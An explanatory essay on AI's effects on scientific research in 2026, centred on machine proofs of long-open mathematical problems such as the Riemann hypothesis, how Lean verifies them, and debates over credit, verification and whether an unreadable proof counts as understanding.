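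Hao and his colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and comparing how widely the points were spread. The papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6% narrower than the others. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. A likely reason for the narrower range is that AI works best where there are plenty of data, which draws scientists towards those subjects.

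The benefits to individual scientists may be smaller than they look, since ambitious, well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. A narrower range of topics also isn't always worse. After biologists found the structure of DNA, it made sense for many of them to work on genes. The study also covers many years before chatbots existed, when using AI usually meant training a program on data. A general model that can discuss any subject might lead people to a wider range of topics, but it might have the opposite effect if a million scientists ask the same few models what to study next.

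In a November 2026 study, OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 postdoctoral researchers and academic staff who had applied for free access to its best models. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that over two-thirds of these scientists used ChatGPT to come up with or refine ideas, although more than half of an average user's messages were about reading and writing. Elisabeth Bik, an expert on research fraud and errors, warned that asking AI for ideas could concentrate research on popular subjects, and OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern.

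OpenAI also surveyed 251 scientists, who thought that AI let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast and that programming would take almost three times as long without it. About 45% said having to check or correct its answers limited its usefulness. According to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026), 98% expected AI to speed up discovery, and about half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

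These answers come from people who wanted ChatGPT enough to apply for it, so they probably do not represent scientists in general. People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Better models may well have reversed the slowdown, but nobody has corrected the bias in people's estimates. OpenAI has not put its study through peer review. To protect users' privacy, it sorted the messages with software and did not have people check the categories. The study is useful evidence of what keen scientists do with ChatGPT, but it does not measure whether they discovered more.

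### Smarter than the best scientists

In early November, Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the best scientists at the start of 2026, but "now it's mostly smarter than them." Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, was scornful and noted that OpenAI has a history of such announcements. A month later, Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help people "discover new science" (Rediff, 2026).

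Altman has a good case if being smart means answering hard questions. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that in 2025 a model scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Models from 2026 have also produced new results in pure mathematics.

The case has been weaker for the rest of a scientist's work. In the same index, the best systems scored below 20% at reproducing the results of astrophysics papers. On another test, which involved answering questions by working through scientific papers, they scored 38.8%, while people with doctorates scored 83.5%. OpenAI found that its own model GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems but 25% on research tasks. These scores are too old to refute a claim about November 2026, and the gap between exam questions and research may have narrowed a lot since. They do show that a system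 can be far better at exam questions than at the work the exam is supposed to predict.

The best evidence on Altman's claim comes from a survey that his company, OpenAI, conducted for its November report, asking its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its latest models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives their answers. Researchers working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with important insights. Another said that the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later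 training and safety still credited people with every idea they named.

If AI were already better than the best scientists at everything that matters for research, it would probably have had more of these ideas. People tend to take credit for ideas that came up in conversation, though, so AI's share may be larger than they remember. The same researchers value the agents highly. Out of 28, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with an experienced human engineer who had only a 2024 model to help. But they also complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth the effort.

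Research taste is hard to teach a model because feedback on whether a question was worth asking comes late. AI companies train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check immediately. A computer can't check the worth of a question that quickly, and even scientists often recognize it only years later, as they did with CRISPR. A developer could train a model to predict which papers people will cite, but that would teach it what is popular and might narrow research further.

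A machine that is bad at choosing ideas can still make discoveries if each idea takes little time or money to test, as EURISKO did in microchip design. Sakana's system can produce many bad papers because each costs only $15. This approach doesn't work for a physicist deciding what to build a particle accelerator for, or a company deciding which drug to take through years of trials. In those fields, choosing better may be worth more than generating many more hypotheses.

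People may not keep this advantage for long. One pretraining researcher at OpenAI told the company that he was better than the models at judging which ideas mattered, but had no confidence that this would last. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Anthropic quotes, has called the present a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people. If he is right, machines will eventually learn to recognise which questions lead to discoveries. Even then, a hospital with money for one project would have to choose between a rare childhood disease and a common disease of old age, and accurate forecasts of both results would not be enough to decide whom it should help.

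## Machine proofs of open mathematical problems, 2026

In 2026 AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, while agents given open-ended research projects in other fields still tended to fail. Mathematics came first because it doesn't require slow laboratory work, such as growing cells, and because software can immediately check a proof written as code. An AI system can therefore try thousands of arguments and discard the bad ones without taking up an expert's time.

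### What a proof assistant checks

The best-known proof assistant is Lean. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

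`theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement that n + n is even for every natural number n, and the rest is the proof. In Mathlib, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof uses n as the value of r, and `rfl` stands for the claim that the two sides are then identical. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks this claim. If the proof used n + 1 instead, the kernel would reject it, because n + n is not the same as (n + 1) + (n + 1).

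The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. If someone defined "even" to mean "any number", Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that such a mistake causes no visible failure, only "a theorem that is true and off target". People can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or use `sorry` to skip an unfinished step. So people still have to read the definitions and the statement, and check for added assumptions.

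In *MENTA v6*, a message to a forum for Lean users, González (2025) announced a formal version of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line labelled as a stub, or temporary stand-in, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. The file therefore did not prove anything about the real function.

People can also cheat on purpose. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), one user recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain for verified proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it. A tool called Comparator checks that a proof establishes a statement written separately. Lean's users wanted to test it before they really needed it, which turned out to be within a year.

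### An old conjecture about distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 make four such pairs. If you push the square over into a diamond until its shorter diagonal also has length 1, they make five. Erdős found that for large n, a grid with the right scale gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

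In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points n in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. The model used algebraic number theory, which was unexpected for a problem in plane geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a paper explaining it, and the Lean website's timeline lists a formal proof of 1.2 million lines. People could therefore both trust and understand the result, which was not true of most of the year's later results.

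### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. Under the official description, a proof of any one of four statements solves the problem. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on it.

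On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the version of the Navier-Stokes problem with an external force. If the proof meets the Clay Institute's conditions, it answers one of the problem's two breakdown statements. It doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without an external force, the question many mathematicians cared about most. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its result in Lean. But in December UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that people had not yet verified the result as confidently as the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

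A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about his work on the subject with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had shown that some related fluid equations break down under a smooth force, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

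Lean can't help with this kind of dispute, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Biologists in Copenhagen had a similar quarrel with Anthropic over enzymes the same month. Such quarrels will probably become more common as AI companies work on the same problems as the scientists who use their products.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* describes one of the results, about the zeta function, as progress towards the Riemann hypothesis.

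The number 722 therefore refers to manuscripts, not established theorems. At two weeks each, one specialist would need about 28 years to check them all. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, a specialist needs to check only the definitions and the statement, which is far quicker. But this confirms only that the theorem is true, and the specialist still has to read the argument to learn anything from it.

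### What the Riemann hypothesis says

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become rarer among larger numbers. A standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. For the first trillion numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error with the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which its value is 0. These zeros are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, each zero contributes a wave to the error that grows roughly as x^β, where β is the zero's real part. Riemann conjectured that β is always 1/2, in which case the error would grow only a little faster than the square root of x. For the first trillion numbers, it would be at most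 about 1.1 million. A zero with a real part of 3/4 could allow far larger errors when x is large enough.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a step towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its staff had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude couldn't, but it showed that at least two-thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians had previously proved this for five-twelfths. This was a large advance by the standards of the field, but even a proof for 99% of the zeros would leave infinitely many that might not satisfy the hypothesis.

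### Alpöge and Claude

On 20 November Alpöge announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had found a proof. He had wanted to solve the problem for most of his life. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating in 2014 he told a television channel that solving it was his dream. It also reports that a month before his announcement Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

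Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution and made each zero count many times, as x = 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted this way, than its degree. If its degree is 1,000 and every solution counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions.

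Mathematicians normally use calculus to find how many times a zero counts, but this doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, if you can halve a whole number 50 times without a remainder, it must be either 0 or more than a quadrillion. If it is also less than a quadrillion, it must be 0.

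A timeline that Alpöge says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November. He wrote that he had steered the work towards the right setting, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

A person chose the problem and the general approach, and the machine apparently supplied some of the decisive ideas. That is a much larger contribution than the computer made to the four-colour theorem, where people had devised the proof. It also exceeds anything Simon and Newell could show for their 1957 forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem, although the question came from Riemann. Anyone can check the proof's code, but outsiders know who did what only from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and published his note the day after the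 company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing the full record of the work.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. He wrote that a version in English was too unreadable to publish, and that he had "hit 250,000+ pages". Three days later he said this figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, Alpöge had used that number in another joke, about different work.

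### How people checked 17 million lines

*Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day, after checking that the problem was stated correctly, the code compiled, the theorem it proved was the intended one, and the proof was valid.

There was unusually good evidence that Alpöge's theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's version of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit Claude's argument. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools found that the theorem matched Mathlib's version exactly.

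A bug in Lean's kernel might still have let a false step through, so the communities also checked the proof with kernels written by other people in other programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Before checking the proof, the communities converted it into plain data so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

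Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof rests on 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations, and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. This version does not cover every function mathematicians would like to apply the hypothesis to.

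The evidence that the theorem is true is now very strong, probably stronger than for most published theorems, which only a few referees may have read closely. The Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted a separate proof on the same day as Alpöge, according to Dagens PS' *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His paper has fewer than 1,000 pages, but unless someone translates it into Lean, specialists will have to read it line by line, which could take much longer than the checks on Alpöge's 17 million lines.

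### Making the proof shorter

Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the main theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8%. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two complete rewrites. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives their sizes.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | about 17 million | 175,187 |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | 801 |
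| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | 792 |

Claude wrote all the new code, while Sernau and his colleagues directed it. Sernau replaced each defined term with its full definition, which produced one very long argument. He then looked for shortcuts that crossed the old divisions between files, and repackaged what was left. Some parts needed new mathematics. Rubinstein checked the compact version too, and the software again found no errors.

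Shortening a formal proof does not turn it into an explanation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but the 22 November draft relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also depend heavily on AI, and no independent person has fully reviewed them. When Sernau published the compact version, he stressed that no mathematician had read it in full.

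### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the $1 million. Under its rules, he must publish the solution in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Only people can receive the prize, so Claude cannot, but the rules don't say how much of the work a person must have done. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had written the rules "in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

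The two-year wait made sense when a subtle mistake could take years to find, but Lean has largely removed that reason. The wait also gives mathematicians time to absorb a proof and decide what it contributes, and they may need longer for this one.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, not to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought people had been uneasy about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true.

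Thurston had once caused a similar problem without a computer. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Few people could follow his written proofs, and other mathematicians soon began leaving the field. Some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background they needed to join in.

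Tao fears that AI could do this to much of mathematics, and has compared its rapid solving of open problems to strip-mining, which extracts ore quickly but ruins the land. Mathematicians would gain theorems but lose the open problems on which students learn to do research. Tao proposes that mathematicians give more credit for digesting a proof than for finding it first. Digesting a proof means working out its main ideas, simplifying them and connecting them with the rest of mathematics.

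The proposal would reward the work that people now most need to do, but it may not protect that work from machines for long. One programmer said online that he had been using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription, to shorten Alpöge's proof, and was about 70% done when Anthropic published its own version. If people compete to digest proofs rather than find them, companies with better models and more computers may win at that too.

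Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, points out that nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Given his work promoting Lean, his objection can't be put down to distrust of the software. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and claim that machine proofs of this kind are not proofs in the sense that matters. In earlier work, De Toffoli argued that people with the right training should be able to share and follow a proof.

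This disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Someone who reserves it for arguments that people can follow can still accept that Alpöge's code leaves almost no doubt about the theorem. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the computer checks proofs more strictly than he does, so the proof will very likely satisfy him too now that it has passed its check. He says he does not understand it yet.

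The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, that no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty, and that AI companies use such milestones as publicity for superintelligence. The association wrote the statement on the day of the announcement, and checks the next day answered most of the objection about certainty. They did not address its worry that a few companies control the machines. Alpöge used a version of Claude that was unavailable to the public, so mathematicians elsewhere could check his result but could not attempt the same work with the same tool.

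### What people can do with a theorem they don't understand

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results on the condition that some form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those that needed only the forms Alpöge proved are now theorems. One is a method for testing whether a number is prime. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that if the generalised hypothesis is true, a number n is prime whenever it passes a quick test for every whole number up to a fairly small limit. Eric Bach later showed that this limit could be:

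2 × (ln n)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with about 100 digits, the method needs at most about 106,000 quick tests, whereas dividing by every possible factor would take longer than the age of the universe. Until November, there was a small chance that a number could pass all the tests without being prime.

The practical gain is small because engineers already had tests for prime numbers that are fast and almost never wrong. In 2002, three Indian computer scientists also found a reasonably fast method that needs no unproved hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They expected much of a proof's value to come from new ideas they could use on other problems, which an unreadable proof does not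 give them.

Machines might be able to use the ideas before most people understand them. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to another family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but adds three axioms, which are supposed to be theorems that others have published. Someone must still check that the axioms match those theorems, so the result remains unconfirmed. If it holds, the method was useful for new mathematics nine days after it appeared, when hardly anyone could have explained it.

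Machines may also help people understand proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked Lean's users to check a proof of his that he was not entirely sure of (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Johan Commelin led the volunteers who translated it into Lean. Their questions helped Scholze see what made his argument work, even though Lean had contributed none of the ideas. A general model that can answer questions about a proof at any hour, for readers at any level, might help much more.

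A proof assistant like Lean can confirm each step of Claude's code, but it can't check an English explanation of the proof, which may be fluent and wrong. One way to test an explanation is to give it to a graduate student and see whether she can prove a slightly different theorem, or say where the argument would fail without one of its assumptions. This takes time and requires graduate students who want to learn number theory.

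Chess offers some hope that people will still do mathematics if machines surpass them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs have since become far better than any person. People still play, and they use the programs to learn. However, every game of chess starts afresh, whereas once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it. People also watch chess because they like to see people compete, while governments pay mathematicians partly for their results. The comparison suggests that mathematics would survive as something people enjoy, but it is much weaker evidence about whether it would survive as a job.

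Mathematicians are divided about whether they want machines to do this work. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*, Alpöge said he felt the loss of "a principal guiding light" but was more impressed by what might follow. Many mathematicians love solving problems and also want to know the answers, so they both lose and gain something when a machine solves a problem first.

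### Sciences that need experiments

Some of the advances in mathematics in 2026 should carry over to other sciences. Claude could combine ideas from distant parts of a subject and follow a difficult argument for weeks, and both abilities would be useful to a physicist or biologist. Much of physics and economics is mathematics that people can check in the same way. Software engineers already use Lean to prove that programs do what they should.

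A kernel can check a proof quickly and with near certainty, but it cannot test a statement about the physical world. For example, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down shows what follows from the equations. It doesn't mean that water in a pipe could reach an infinite speed, because the equations treat water as perfectly continuous, while real water is made of molecules. Finding out where the equations stop describing water requires physical measurements.

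People who use Lean have to check that a formal statement means what they think it does. Scientists similarly have to check that every model they use matches what it is meant to describe, which is usually harder. Experts can agree that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which takes about a page, is correct, but nobody can define Alzheimer's disease precisely enough for a proof based on the definition to hold for patients.

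Failed attempts also cost far more when each one needs an experiment, so the speed of mathematical research in 2026 is poor evidence of how quickly machines could find cures.

Thurston's objection is weaker in medicine, where most people want research mainly for what it can do. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Few patients would refuse an operation for that reason. Doctors need some understanding to predict who will react badly to a drug, or whether it will work for a related disease. But a patient can benefit from a cure that no one understands, while a mathematician who wants to know why the primes behave as they do has to understand the proof.
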